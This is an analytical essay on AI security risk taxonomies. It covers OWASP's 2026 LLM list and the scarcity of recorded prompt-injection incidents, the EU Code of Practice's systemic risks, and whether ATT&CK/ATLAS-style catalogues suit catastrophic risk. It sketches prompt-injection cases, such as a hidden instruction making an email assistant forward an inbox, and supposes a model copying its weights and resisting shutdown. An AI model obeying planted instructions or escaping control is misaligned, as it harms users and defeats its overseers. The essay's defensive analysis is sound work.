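The vote also has weaknesses. People who sell protection against a risk have a motive to rank it highly, and even those with nothing to sell may overestimate a problem they work on every day. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, notes that Wilson, who led the 2026 list with Rock Lambros, is also an executive at the security company Exabeam, and advises reading Wilson's column on the list with both jobs in mind. The project's new sponsors include F5 and WitnessAI (OWASP, 2026), which both have a commercial interest in AI security. None of this shows that the vote was biased, but it is a reason to want an outside check, and a quarter of the weight is a fairly weak one.

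An example with invented scores shows how much the weight can matter. Suppose entry A scores 1.0 in the vote and 0.1 on incidents, while entry B scores 0.7 on both. With incidents at 25%:

- **A:** 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775
- **B:** 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.70

A comes first when incidents make up 25% of the score. If the incident weight is *w*, A scores 1 − 0.9*w* and B always scores 0.7, so they tie when *w* is one third, and B leads above that. If votes and incidents counted equally, A would score 0.55. An entry C, with 0.2 in the vote and 0.9 on incidents, would score 0.375 at the 25% weight and would overtake B only if incidents made up more than about 71% of the total.

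In this example, weighting incidents at 40% instead of 25% changes which risk ranks first, even with the same votes and records. The right weight can't be determined from the data, because it depends on how much one trusts each source.

### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

Prompt injection came first in the vote. On incidents alone it would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. (At least ten other categories must therefore have had more incidents, so the classifiers presumably worked with a longer list than the published one.)

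OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working. But an attack that criminals rarely try would also produce a low count. The explanation may also be impossible to disprove, because many incidents would have been taken to show that prompt injection is dangerous, and few are taken to show how hard people have to fight it.

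It is also hard to reconcile with other statements from people at OWASP. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP researcher, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June 2026. If attackers are ahead, one would expect many successful attacks.

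Both claims could be true if the protection comes from outside the model. Suppose a hidden instruction tells an email assistant to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The assistant tries to obey but has no permission to send email, so there is no incident to report. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), a summary from a French-language security site, instead credits preventive filters that companies have deployed widely. Attackers fool models often but achieve little if permissions provide most of the protection, whereas they seldom fool the models at all if filters do.

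Alternatively, practitioners may overrate the risk of prompt injection. It is new, easy to demonstrate and interesting to researchers, but a criminal who wants a company's data may find it easier to send an ordinary phishing email. ATLAS labels direct prompt injection as Realized, but that label requires only one real incident.

The low count could also come from how the classifiers sorted the records, since OWASP's ten entries describe different parts of an attack. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 edition that arranges them in three rings. The outer ring contains ways in: prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring contains conditions that make an attack worse, such as excessive agency and improper output handling. The centre contains the final harms, which are disclosure of sensitive information, unbounded consumption and misinformation. A single incident can involve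 all three rings. For example, an assistant might read a poisoned web page and, because it has more access than it needs, send customer records to the attacker. That incident involves prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure. A classifier that had to choose one label might well choose disclosure, because the victim noticed the missing data and may never have learned how the attacker got it.

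The incident results partly fit this third reading. Misinformation and sensitive information disclosure, both final harms, ranked well on incidents. But Unbounded Consumption is also a final harm, and Help Net Security attributes its rise to the voters, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The most useful evidence would be a count of attempted prompt injections. Companies that run chatbots can log the inputs they block. The logs should show many serious attempts and few successes if defences explain the low number of incidents, but few serious attempts if the risk is overrated. Analysts would have to separate criminals from researchers and curious users, who also type injection prompts.

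Comparing well-defended applications with neglected ones that hold similar data would also help. If OWASP's explanation is right, the neglected ones should suffer far more successful attacks. If criminals mostly leave those alone too, they probably aren't very interested in the method. New products with few protections offer a natural test. Researchers broke into OpenClaw in several ways within days, but the test is whether criminals did the same before anyone fixed the flaws. Laboratory tests with the defences switched off would show how many attacks those defences stop, but not whether criminals would choose to use those attacks.

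OWASP could check the sorting by labeling a few hundred of the 6,639 records twice, once by how the incident began and once by the harm that followed. If many of the incidents began with prompt injection, the classifiers' labels would explain much of the gap. Private records from insurers or incident-response firms could show what the public databases leave out.

OWASP's explanation is plausible, particularly the part about incidents that never reach a public database. But without evidence of this kind, prompt injection ranks first because practitioners believe it should, and the incident data neither confirms nor refutes that belief.

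### Why misinformation has so many

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom among voters but near the top by incidents, the widest gap between the two rankings of any risk on the list. It finished seventh.

OWASP concludes that this failure happens more often than the voters assume. Invicti suggests that many teams underestimate the risk because they still judge it by how people used language models in the past. A false answer in a chat window may mislead one user, but in newer systems other programs act on the answer. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, which an engineer then spends three hours investigating. If the assistant could also change the live system, it might try to fix something that already worked.

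Part of the gap may again come from the sources. A false answer can occur without an attacker, and the person who relied on it can usually recognise it afterwards without a technical investigation. A database of AI harms should therefore collect many such cases, while a successful intrusion may go unnoticed for months. Counting the cases in each source database separately would show how much this affects misinformation's position.

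The voters may also have had good reasons. They were judging which risks matter most, and someone can think that false answers are very common but usually do little harm, or that they are a matter for quality control. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about and the incidents measure what has caused harm. But a count of incidents is also a poor measure of harm, because it treats three wasted hours and a stolen customer database as one incident each. To tell whether the voters were wrong about misinformation, we would need to know how much harm its incidents caused.

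The votes and incidents agree more closely on Sensitive Information Disclosure, which OWASP says it is most confident about, and on Excessive Agency. Agreement between two imperfect measures is better evidence than either one alone, so the published method supports ranking these two risks highly more strongly than it supports ranking prompt injection first.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, has criticized the Excessive Agency entry. He told ReversingLabs that restricting what an AI system can do also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. He objects mainly to the remedy. A system with broad powers may repair itself faster, but this doesn't show that unnecessary powers cause little damage in the meantime.

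### What a rank means

The list ranks its ten entries relative to one another but doesn't show how far apart they are, so first and second could be almost level while second and third are far apart. An entry can also fall without becoming any less dangerous. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth, which Patel attributes to the greater urgency of the entries above it. If defences improved against every risk on the list, all ten ranks might stay the same.

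The ranks also don't measure probability. Readers can't infer from Excessive Agency's third place how likely a given application is to suffer from it this year, and they can't calculate that from the incident data without a count of the applications exposed. The ranks don't measure severity of harm either. The scores combine practitioners' sense of importance with a record of frequency, so a frequent but minor problem could rank next to a rare disaster.

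A developer therefore can't simply work down the list from the top. Excessive Agency poses little risk to a chatbot that has no tools and answers questions from a fixed script of company policies, but it may be the greatest risk for the same company's payment assistant. Respan recommends going through all ten entries and naming the feature that exposes the application to each. Eric concludes from OWASP's diagram that a team should first decide which final harm would be worst for its system, then work outwards to the conditions and entry points that could lead to it.

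Whatever the ranking, the project leads' main advice to developers is to assume that someone will fool the model and to design the rest of the system so that "nothing important breaks". Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that makes login software, gave ReversingLabs an example: if a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of the whole database, the breach is a minor event recorded in a log. The 2026 list mainly covers models used as components of an application, and OWASP has a separate list for agents.

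## Three answers to whether the format suits catastrophic risk

Lists of catastrophic AI risks are much shorter than ATLAS, and their entries are much broader. The three possible answers to whether someone could usefully rebuild these lists from techniques and cases are yes, no, and only in part. Choosing an answer requires knowing what the lists contain now.

### What the EU's list contains

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes a list that many leading developers have agreed to use. General-purpose models, such as those behind popular chatbots, can do many kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the Code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security,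 and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its chairs assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. The text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four "systemic risks":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for example by making them easier for malicious people to obtain.
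- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must always assess these four and also look for others. "Systemic" is a legal term and covers more than catastrophes. The AI Act, as quoted in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial edition of the text, defines a systemic risk roughly as one that comes specifically from the most advanced models' capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. A manipulation campaign could meet that definition and still fall far short of a catastrophe.

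Beneath the four risks, the Code also lists 14 capabilities, such as evading human oversight; 10 "propensities", such as a tendency to resist changes to a model's goals; and 13 other sources of risk, such as access to tools. These describe a model and its circumstances rather than the steps by which a harm would come about, so even the Code's most detailed entries differ in kind from ATLAS techniques.

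### Cyber offence beside an ATLAS technique

The table sets cyber offence beside Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, the ATLAS technique in which an agent's own tool sends private data to an attacker.

| | Cyber offence (EU Code) | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (ATLAS) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Whole campaigns, from finding software flaws to running attacks on a large scale | One way of getting stolen data out |
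| Role of the AI system | It helps the attacker | The attacker turns it against its owner |
| Why it is on the list | The drafters' judgement of the risk's nature and sources, and international practice | Evidence that the method works; ATLAS rates it Realized |
| What a defender can do with it | Decide what to assess and which level of risk is acceptable | Restrict the tool, then test whether data still gets out |
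| Probability and severity | The company must estimate both | The entry has no field for either |

A security engineer who has to prevent "cyber offence" doesn't yet know what to build. With the ATLAS entry, the engineer can start right away by listing the tools that can send data outside the company and removing those the agent doesn't need.

The two entries also differ in subject. The Code's entry is about a model that helps someone attack a power grid, whereas ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI systems themselves. Splitting cyber offence into smaller parts would therefore mostly produce ATT&CK techniques, such as phishing and credential theft. Guru, Moix and Klein have already coded attackers' use of AI in this way. Of the Code's four risks, cyber offence most clearly has a detailed vocabulary.

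### Yes: small units are useful, and the format has travelled

The argument that the format suits catastrophic risk is reconstructed from MITRE's claims about computer security and fraud and from other people's attempts to use the format elsewhere. MITRE's fraud documents contain no claims about catastrophic AI risk.

One argument for the format is that a tester can try a single technique against a system, fix the weakness and try again, which nobody can do with a heading like "loss of control". Companies that use the same name for a technique can also compare results. Each technique's entry can list defences, and its maintainers can revise it without reopening the whole taxonomy. MITRE updates ATLAS monthly, whereas the chairs of the Code's safety chapter suggested regular reviews at intervals such as two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases.

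Fraud is the best-documented example of the format moving to a new subject. In May 2025, *Fight Fraud with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) said that fraud had no comprehensive, detailed list comparable to ATT&CK. MITRE released one, the Fight Fraud Framework (F3), on 9 April 2026 (MITRE, 2026). *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) says F3 is needed because fraud analysts and cyber defenders each see a different part of a criminal's activity and struggle to connect what they know.

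*MITRE Fight Fraud Framework™ (MITRE F3™)*, the design paper by Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), describes how F3 adapts ATT&CK to fraud. F3 has tactics, techniques and sub-techniques, and where ATT&CK already has a suitable technique, F3 uses the same identifier. Five of its seven tactics have names from ATT&CK. The two new ones are Positioning, in which the criminal prepares an account or transaction for the theft, and Monetization, in which the criminal turns stolen assets into usable money.

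Suppose a criminal tricks a bank customer into giving up a password (Initial Access), changes the account's settings (Positioning), starts a transfer (Execution) and moves the proceeds into a form that is hard to trace (Monetization). The cyber team might notice only the stolen password, and the fraud team only the transfer. F3 lets both teams record what they saw as parts of one sequence. The bank can then choose a response for each step, such as temporarily lowering transaction limits or adding checks on large transfers.

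F3 also has rules for keeping labels stable. MITRE raises a technique's version number by a whole unit when it changes the name or scope, and by less when it adds an example or reference. An analyst can therefore see whether a label applied to an incident a year ago still means the same thing. A catastrophic-risk taxonomy would need similar rules if regulators wanted to compare companies' reports over several years.

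DISARM extends the format to disinformation, arranging campaign methods under tactics much as ATT&CK arranges intruders' methods. ATT&CK's designers wouldn't count such a list as ATT&CK, but DISARM shows that others can borrow the structure. DISARM's subject also overlaps with harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four risks. The Stack reported that in 2026 Google DeepMind built a taxonomy of rogue-AI behaviour based on ATT&CK's approach.

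F3 is limited evidence for yes, because fraud has almost everything the format needs. It has human offenders who repeat what works, and it produces a huge number of cases. Sundar cites an estimate of $485.6 billion in worldwide losses for 2023. Bergeron and colleagues also had four earlier fraud frameworks to draw on, including one from the payments company Stripe. One of their design principles is that the bank must see a technique's effects during the incident, which would be an odd condition for a catastrophe. F3 therefore shows that the format can be applied outside computer security, but not that it can be applied where cases are rare. F3 is also too new for anyone to know whether it reduces fraud.

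Links between techniques and defences also need caution, because a listed defence may not work well. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon in which high coverage of ATT&CK techniques could hide gaps in how well the detections worked. It also concludes from a study of 144 detection rules for Windows logs that matching a rule to a technique doesn't show how deep or good the detection is. A company might list a defence against every step towards a catastrophe and still have several that fail in practice.

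### No: the format assumes things that catastrophes may lack

The case for answering no is also a reconstruction. Some parts come from published criticism of ATLAS, which was about ordinary AI security. Other parts follow from comparing MITRE's design rules with the Code's provisions for companies.

One difficulty is that the format presupposes an attacker. Bergeron and colleagues require every F3 technique to describe the behaviour of a "fraud actor", and they write the entries from that person's point of view. The Code's first risk includes accidents. If a well-meaning technician follows a model's mistaken advice and releases a pathogen, there is no hostile goal to enter as a tactic. Loss of control is harder to classify. According to the Code, it may emerge from misalignment, where a model's behaviour departs from what people intend or value. One could treat the model as the attacker,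 but it may have no plan that resembles an intruder's.

The format also depends on documented attacks. Bergeron and colleagues defend this for F3 as MITRE did for ATT&CK, arguing that it keeps out "theoretical techniques". That makes sense for a bank, which loses little by ignoring a fraud nobody has tried. But leaving out a method of causing mass death because nobody has used it yet could be a terrible mistake.

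This objection applies less to ATLAS than to F3 because ATLAS includes researchers' demonstrations, but a demonstration still needs a suitable system and a safe way to carry out the attack. Researchers could take over OpenClaw on their own machines, but they can't release a pathogen to test whether a sequence of steps works.

The Code instead invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment, and asks companies to take account of trends in AI development. Past incidents are one of eight suggested sources of background information, alongside forecasts and interviews with experts. A company can therefore assess a risk that has no recorded cases, although its assessment may rest on little more than judgement.

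A catalogue of past attacks is also most useful when attackers repeat themselves. ATT&CK's entry on phishing is useful because attackers keep sending phishing emails. The Code lists speed and irreversibility among the features that can contribute to a systemic risk. If the first case did permanent damage on a very large scale, a record of it would come too late to prevent the worst harm. Someone who answers yes could reply that the smaller steps do recur. Criminals might steal credentials thousands of times before anyone used stolen credentials to cause a catastrophe, and defenders could learn from those earlier thefts. This reply is fairly strong for cyber attacks but weaker where nobody has yet taken the dangerous step.

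The remaining objection is that a list of techniques gives neither likelihood nor severity. Companies that follow the Code must estimate both for every systemic risk, and an ATLAS entry would help with neither estimate. The estimates can be in words, such as an "unlikely" risk with a "high" impact, or in numbers, such as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros.

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) attributes this objection to *Three challenges to secure AI systems in the context of AI regulations* (Hamon and colleagues, 2024). According to *CORTEX*, that article argues that ATLAS is a robust taxonomy but has no way to prioritise risks or weight them by impact, so it is a tool for threat intelligence and not for scoring.

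The description is accurate, but it is a criticism only if someone expects ATLAS to produce scores. Security teams already use the separate Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The maturity levels that MITRE has since added don't measure severity either, because they grade the evidence rather than the harm.

Muhammad and colleagues propose their own scoring system, which adds the missing numbers to the technical categories and starts from more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents. They base likelihood on how often each type of failure appears in the records, so the most frequent types score 5 and rare or emerging ones may score 1 or 2. A kind of catastrophe that has never happened would therefore start with a low likelihood score.

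Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) criticise the scope of ATLAS instead. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, they find that ATLAS and the OWASP lists have limited coverage of agents, harmful content and the stages of an AI system's life. Their table gives ATLAS a "Yes" for AI security, a "Partial" for life cycle and supply chain, and a "No" for content safety, systems with several agents or tools, systems that combine text with images or sound, and unified integration. Cisco's own framework gets a "Yes" in all seven rows.

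Cisco sells AI security products, so one would expect its staff to rate their own framework generously. The "No" for agents and tools also looks harsh for December 2025, since MITRE and Zenity had added techniques for agents that autumn. Perhaps Chang and colleagues were thinking mainly of several agents working together. The missing content harms are more relevant to catastrophic risk, because a person can use a model for large-scale manipulation without attacking it. But this is a gap in what ATLAS covers, and DISARM suggests that a list of techniques can cover manipulation.

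### In part: broad categories on top, techniques where the steps are known

A compromise would keep the broad categories and attach techniques only where people know the steps. This position is again a reconstruction, mainly from the Code's procedure for assessing risk. The Code doesn't present that procedure as a way of combining its list with ATT&CK or ATLAS.

Under the Code, a company writes scenarios for each systemic risk. It then models the risk, which means specifying the pathways by which the harm could come about, and estimates probability and severity. Techniques would fit into the modelling stage. For cyber offence, an assessment might look like this:

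1. **Risk:** cyber offence.
2. **Scenario:** criminals with little technical skill use a model to attack a regional electricity company.
3. **Pathway:** the model writes convincing emails to employees (Phishing), helps the criminals copy passwords from a computer's memory (OS Credential Dumping), guides them to other machines (Lateral Movement), and helps them shut systems down (Impact).
4. **Estimate:** the company judges how likely the criminals are to succeed with the model's help, and how much damage they would do.

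Only the third stage uses ATT&CK's vocabulary. Evaluators could test whether the model helps with each step, but the estimate would need other evidence, such as how many groups want to attack electricity companies and how quickly engineers could restore power.

The same method would cover loss of control less completely. Suppose a model copies its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an outside server. The first steps might resemble ordinary data theft, and existing techniques could describe them. How the copy might then keep running, obtain money and resist being shut down is much harder to break into known steps. The company would have to describe that part in a prose scenario and mark it as uncertain.

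Shared technique names would also address a weakness in the Code. Each company decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, so a regulator could struggle to compare two companies' descriptions of the same pathway. MITRE wrote ATT&CK to solve much the same problem.

The Code's glossary allows for pathways without an attacker. Its drafters chose the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity, although they acknowledge that the two are often used interchangeably. A company can therefore model both an accident and a deliberate attack under the same heading, and use techniques only for the attack.

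Cisco's framework has a somewhat similar layout. Chang and colleagues divide technical threats into 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, and they list 25 categories of harmful content separately. They designed the framework for companies that use AI and don't offer it as a model for catastrophic risk, but it shows that one taxonomy can describe attacks step by step and sort other harms by type.

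The main danger of the compromise is that uneven detail could mislead people. If a taxonomy listed 200 techniques under cyber offence and five under loss of control, a manager might conclude that cyber offence is the greater risk, when the numbers reflect only how much people have recorded. Coverage scores could make this worse, because a company can raise its score by working on the risks that already have long lists. The maintainers would at least have to mark clearly where the lists are incomplete.

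Under the compromise, the maintainers also have to decide when a step counts as "known". If they require a real incident, most biological and loss-of-control pathways will have no techniques. If they accept an expert's plausible guess, the result will be close to a full technique-level taxonomy, with weak evidence behind many entries.

### Five questions that separate the answers

The choice between the three answers depends on five questions:

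- **Cases:** can a catalogue that starts from recorded cases cover an event that has never happened? The case for yes needs demonstrations and smaller incidents to stand in for the missing catastrophe.
- **Actors:** can the format describe an AI system that acts against its operators, or a harm that nobody intended? The Code's definition of "insider threats" already includes AI models, but this doesn't help with accidents.
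- **Likelihood and severity:** can people add sound estimates to a list of techniques, or does a catastrophe need a different method from the start? The compromise works only if the estimates can come from elsewhere.
- **Consistent labelling:** do different people, using the same or different vocabularies, give one attack the same labels? If they don't, much of the promised benefit of a shared language disappears.
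- **Publication:** how much detail can maintainers publish before the list helps the people it is meant to stop? The problem is most serious for biological and chemical weapons, where a useful entry for a defender might also be a useful instruction for an attacker.

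## Can a catalogue built on cases cover events that have not happened?

If a catalogue admits a method only after someone has recorded an attacker using it, the worst attacks will be missing until they happen, which is too late for the people who most needed the warning.

A catalogue that accepts only techniques from recorded attacks may still cover many steps of an unprecedented disaster, because smaller attacks can include the same steps. It leaves out only the steps that no smaller attack includes, which will often be the last ones. How much this omission matters depends on how many such steps there are and on whether anything other than a recorded attack can serve as evidence for them.

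### How little an empty record proves

ATLAS's predecessor appeared in October 2020, so this kind of record for AI systems goes back about six years. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance of six years passing without it is 0.999⁶, or about 0.994. The catastrophe therefore has only about a 0.6% chance of appearing in six years of records.

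If an event had a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, a six-year record would contain no cases of it 94% of the time. Even with a yearly chance of 1 in 10, the record would contain none 53% of the time. Six years without a case therefore tell us almost nothing about whether the yearly chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

Statisticians have a handy rule for this situation. Suppose an event has the same unknown probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, and it never occurs. The chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that the result leaves reasonably open, set this chance at 5%:

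- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Any higher rate would produce at least one event in more than 95% of such series, so 3/*n* is an upper limit at 95% confidence.

Suppose testers ask a model 60 times to carry out a dangerous step and it fails every time. The 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3/60, or 5% (4.9% without the approximation). At a 5% success rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and often they aren't. Testers who send the same prompt 60 times learn rather little about how the model responds to other prompts.

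The approximation is too rough for six years without an event, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 39% on the annual probability. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without an event. Safety engineers can sometimes shorten the wait by watching many similar things at once, since 1,000 power stations provide 3,000 station-years in three years. Nobody can do that for an event that would affect the whole world. AI systems also change so quickly that the absence of an event in 2021 is weak evidence about 2027. The absence of events may also be partly due to good defences, as OWASP argues about prompt injection, and in that case it is no reason to remove them.

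The arithmetic shows that a lack of cases is a poor reason to leave a severe threat out of the catalogue. It does not show that any particular catastrophe is likely, because an impossible event would also have no recorded cases. Anyone who wants to include a severe threat therefore needs other evidence.

### How MITRE filled a matrix with few cases

MITRE has already faced a smaller version of this problem with industrial control systems, the computers that run physical processes in power stations, refineries and waterworks. When MITRE (2020) released a separate ATT&CK matrix for them, it described the possible effects of an attack as ranging from lost productivity to serious harm to human life. Otis Alexander, one of the engineers responsible for ATT&CK, had told the security news site CyberScoop that the framework should account for the "full gamut of adversary behavior".

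*Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Srinivasan and Karimi, 2025) lists only 22 major incidents or groups of incidents between 2000 and 2022, and classes only ten as aimed at the control systems themselves. The other twelve usually started in ordinary office computers and then stopped production. Some of the ten did serious physical damage, but none of the results the paper gives includes a death.

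Figures from MITRE's release notes for version 20 show how much further the industrial matrix has to stretch its evidence than the Enterprise one:

| ATT&CK version 20 | Enterprise | Industrial control |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 227 | 78 |
| Sub-techniques | 479 | 26 |
| Attacker groups | 178 | 14 |
| Campaigns | 57 | 10 |
| Pieces of software | 842 | 25 |
| Techniques per group | 1.3 | 5.6 |
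| Techniques per campaign | 4.0 | 7.8 |

Fourteen groups and 10 campaigns seem a narrow base for 78 techniques. The groups and campaigns overlap, and they are not a full count of incidents.

Part of the explanation is that one attack can supply many entries. The malware Industroyer, which cut power in part of Kyiv in 2016, mapped the network, found the relevant computers and sent unauthorised commands to switches and circuit breakers. It also put protective devices into the mode engineers use to install new firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. That mode is legitimate, but a device left in it may stop doing its job. MITRE's *Activate Firmware Update Mode* (2020) gives Industroyer as the recorded case.

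MITRE's editors also accepted research as evidence. *MITRE ATT&CK for Industrial Control Systems* (Alexander, Belisle and Steele, 2020) uses the same four grades of evidence as the main ATT&CK design paper, including the grade for methods that nobody has reported in use. Its example is PLC-Blaster, a worm for Siemens controllers, the small computers that operate equipment such as valves and motors. The worm had "not yet been seen in the wild", but Alexander, Belisle and Steele thought it useful enough to attackers, or likely enough to be used, to include. It searches the network for another controller, stops it, copies itself across and restarts the controller. MITRE's page *PLC-Blaster* (2019) links the worm to eight techniques. The page lists its type as "malware" and mentions only in the description that it is a proof of concept.

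Other entries rest on resemblance. In Module Firmware, an attacker installs malicious firmware on a component of a controller, such as its network card. MITRE's *Module Firmware* (2020) describes several things the attacker might do next, including a worm that spreads to every device of the same model. At the end of 2025, more than five years after MITRE created the entry, it still had no procedure examples. (MITRE's staff may know of private reports, so this doesn't prove that nobody has done it.)

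MITRE's *Modify Firmware* (2026) records four cases of a closely related technique, System Firmware, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power companies and attacks in Poland in 2025. It also lists all 12 mitigations given for Module Firmware, plus one more. Defenders could therefore prepare for Module Firmware, which has no recorded cases, largely by preparing for System Firmware. For detection, MITRE's *Detection of Module Firmware* (2025) more specifically recommends looking for firmware sent to one module's slot from a workstation that isn't on the approved list.

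Alexander and colleagues build this kind of inference into their rules. They link a technique to a class of equipment if someone has used it against that class, or if the class shares a function or platform with one already linked. When a report shows a technique serving one tactic, the editors may ask whether it could plausibly serve another for which they have no data. So even a matrix that MITRE describes as largely empirical contains a good deal of extrapolation, most of it to cases similar to those already observed.

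### What Stuxnet and Triton added

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was the first known malware to damage an industrial control system. Srinivasan and Karimi say that it arrived on a USB drive and ruined up to 10% of the 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. In 2009, a catalogue limited to past cases would have had no entry for malware that destroys machines. It could have had a broader entry for causing physical harm through false commands, because in 2000 an insider with radio access to a sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, had released 265,000 gallons of untreated sewage.

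Stuxnet also helped justify particular entries. Alexander and colleagues cite it in their reasoning for Man in the Middle, in which an attacker intercepts and alters the messages between two devices. They admit that there were few recorded uses of the technique against industrial equipment, so one thoroughly studied attack can evidently have a large influence on what such a catalogue includes.

The 2017 Triton attack is closer to the problem of catastrophe. Many plants have one system that runs the process and a second that shuts it down if conditions become dangerous. The safety system rarely has to act, so a fault in it can stay hidden until it is needed. Triton's operators reached an engineering workstation for the safety system and communicated with the safety controller. The recorded result was an accidental shutdown. Without an explosion, engineers got evidence that attackers could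 reach the last automatic protection.

The industrial matrix has a tactic called Inhibit Response Function, which means stopping safeguards from responding to a failure or hazard. It wasn't in the first two versions of the tactic list. The first had Disruption and Destruction, and the second had Compromise Integrity and Physical Impact. Alexander and colleagues attribute the changes to better information sharing and more detailed incident reports. I think the best reason to want real cases is that they corrected the categories here as well as filling them. People who categorize an unfamiliar catastrophe by reasoning alone will probably get some of the categories wrong.

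The analogy has limits. By the time MITRE released the matrix, attackers had already broken centrifuges, cut off electricity and tampered with a safety controller. A lethal attack had not yet happened, but it would probably have used similar steps. Loss of control over an AI system may not resemble past incidents as closely.

### PR3TACK: a catalogue of unseen attacks

PR3TACK, which appeared in July 2026, does not require cases. Vishal Thakur of the software company Atlassian created it to list plausible attack methods that nobody has yet observed in real use. According to Help Net Security's *PR3TACK preemptive framework maps threats before attackers use them*, contributors describe a technique, assess its feasibility and potential impact, and suggest defences. They can also include working code, but do not have to.

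The first matrix has 17 tactics. Some have familiar names, such as Execution and Persistence. Among the new tactics, Pre-Positioning covers slow preparation, such as planting code in an open-source project long before using it. Governance Subversion covers manipulation of purchasing, policy and standards. One entry under it describes attackers who become a trusted supplier to gain a long-term foothold, and the suggested countermeasures are supplier verification and procurement audits.

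PR3TACK sorts its entries into three tiers. High priority means that working proof-of-concept code exists. Medium means that someone has made a technical argument which still needs validation. Low covers methods that come from academic research or from investigations still under way. These tiers match ATLAS's maturity levels only roughly:

| Evidence for a method | ATLAS | PR3TACK |
|---|---|---|
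| An attacker used it in a real incident | Realized | Outside the framework |
| It worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system | Demonstrated | High, if there is working code |
| It worked in a research setting | Feasible | High with working code, otherwise probably Low |
| Someone has given technical reasons why it should work | No level | Medium |
| Researchers are still investigating it | No level | Low |

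ATLAS's lowest level requires that a method has worked somewhere, while PR3TACK has two tiers for methods that may never have worked. The order of those two tiers is a little odd, because an untested argument can rank above a laboratory result with no released code.

For catastrophic risk, PR3TACK's bigger difficulty is that it sets priority by the strength of the evidence. A minor trick with working code is therefore rated High, while a method that could kill thousands of people, but that no responsible person would build, is rated Medium at best. ATLAS avoids this confusion by calling its levels "maturity".

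Thakur's examples support the complaint that ATT&CK has gaps, but they don't show that anyone can predict attacks before they happen. According to Help Net Security, the project's materials mention two working methods that stayed outside ATT&CK: abuse of a Windows feature called atom tables, and a ransomware family's command to shut down all of a victim's virtual machines. The project says that such attacks did real harm, so they were already in use. A fairer test would be to freeze the list now and count, in a few years, how many entries attackers have used and how many new attacks it missed. PR3TACK is only at version 0.1 and has no such record.

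### The price of a looser rule

Alexander and colleagues justify "avoiding theoretical behavior" on the grounds that defenders have limited resources and need to know where to put them. Each entry creates work. Version 20 of the industrial matrix has 302 detection analytics for its 104 techniques and sub-techniques, about three each. At that rate, a hundred speculative entries would need about 300 more, and the people who wrote and ran them would have less time for attacks already happening.

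A catalogue of plausible attacks also has no obvious stopping point. It can grow for as long as contributors have ideas, whereas a catalogue of observed attacks grows only when new attacks are observed. One of PR3TACK's entries, for example, concerns a peripheral device whose harmless-looking firmware delivers malicious code once someone plugs it in. A keyboard, a webcam and a docking station could each have its own entry, and so could every way of hiding the code.

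Comparing the cost of preparing for an attack with the cost of the attack itself justifies a much looser rule for catastrophes than for card fraud, but it does not show where to set the limit. If a successful attack would cost 10,000 times as much as preparation that reliably prevents it, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of the attack exceeds 1 in 10,000. However, nobody can say whether the chance of an untried attack is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and if the imagined harm is large enough, almost any chance would justify preparing.

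I think a better limit would be to admit an unobserved method only if it calls for a defence or test that the existing entries don't provide. This builds on one of the questions MITRE asks about new techniques, which is whether they need different detection and mitigation. Module Firmware would pass because it has separate detection, even though its mitigations are all familiar. Another ten kinds of infected peripheral probably wouldn't pass.

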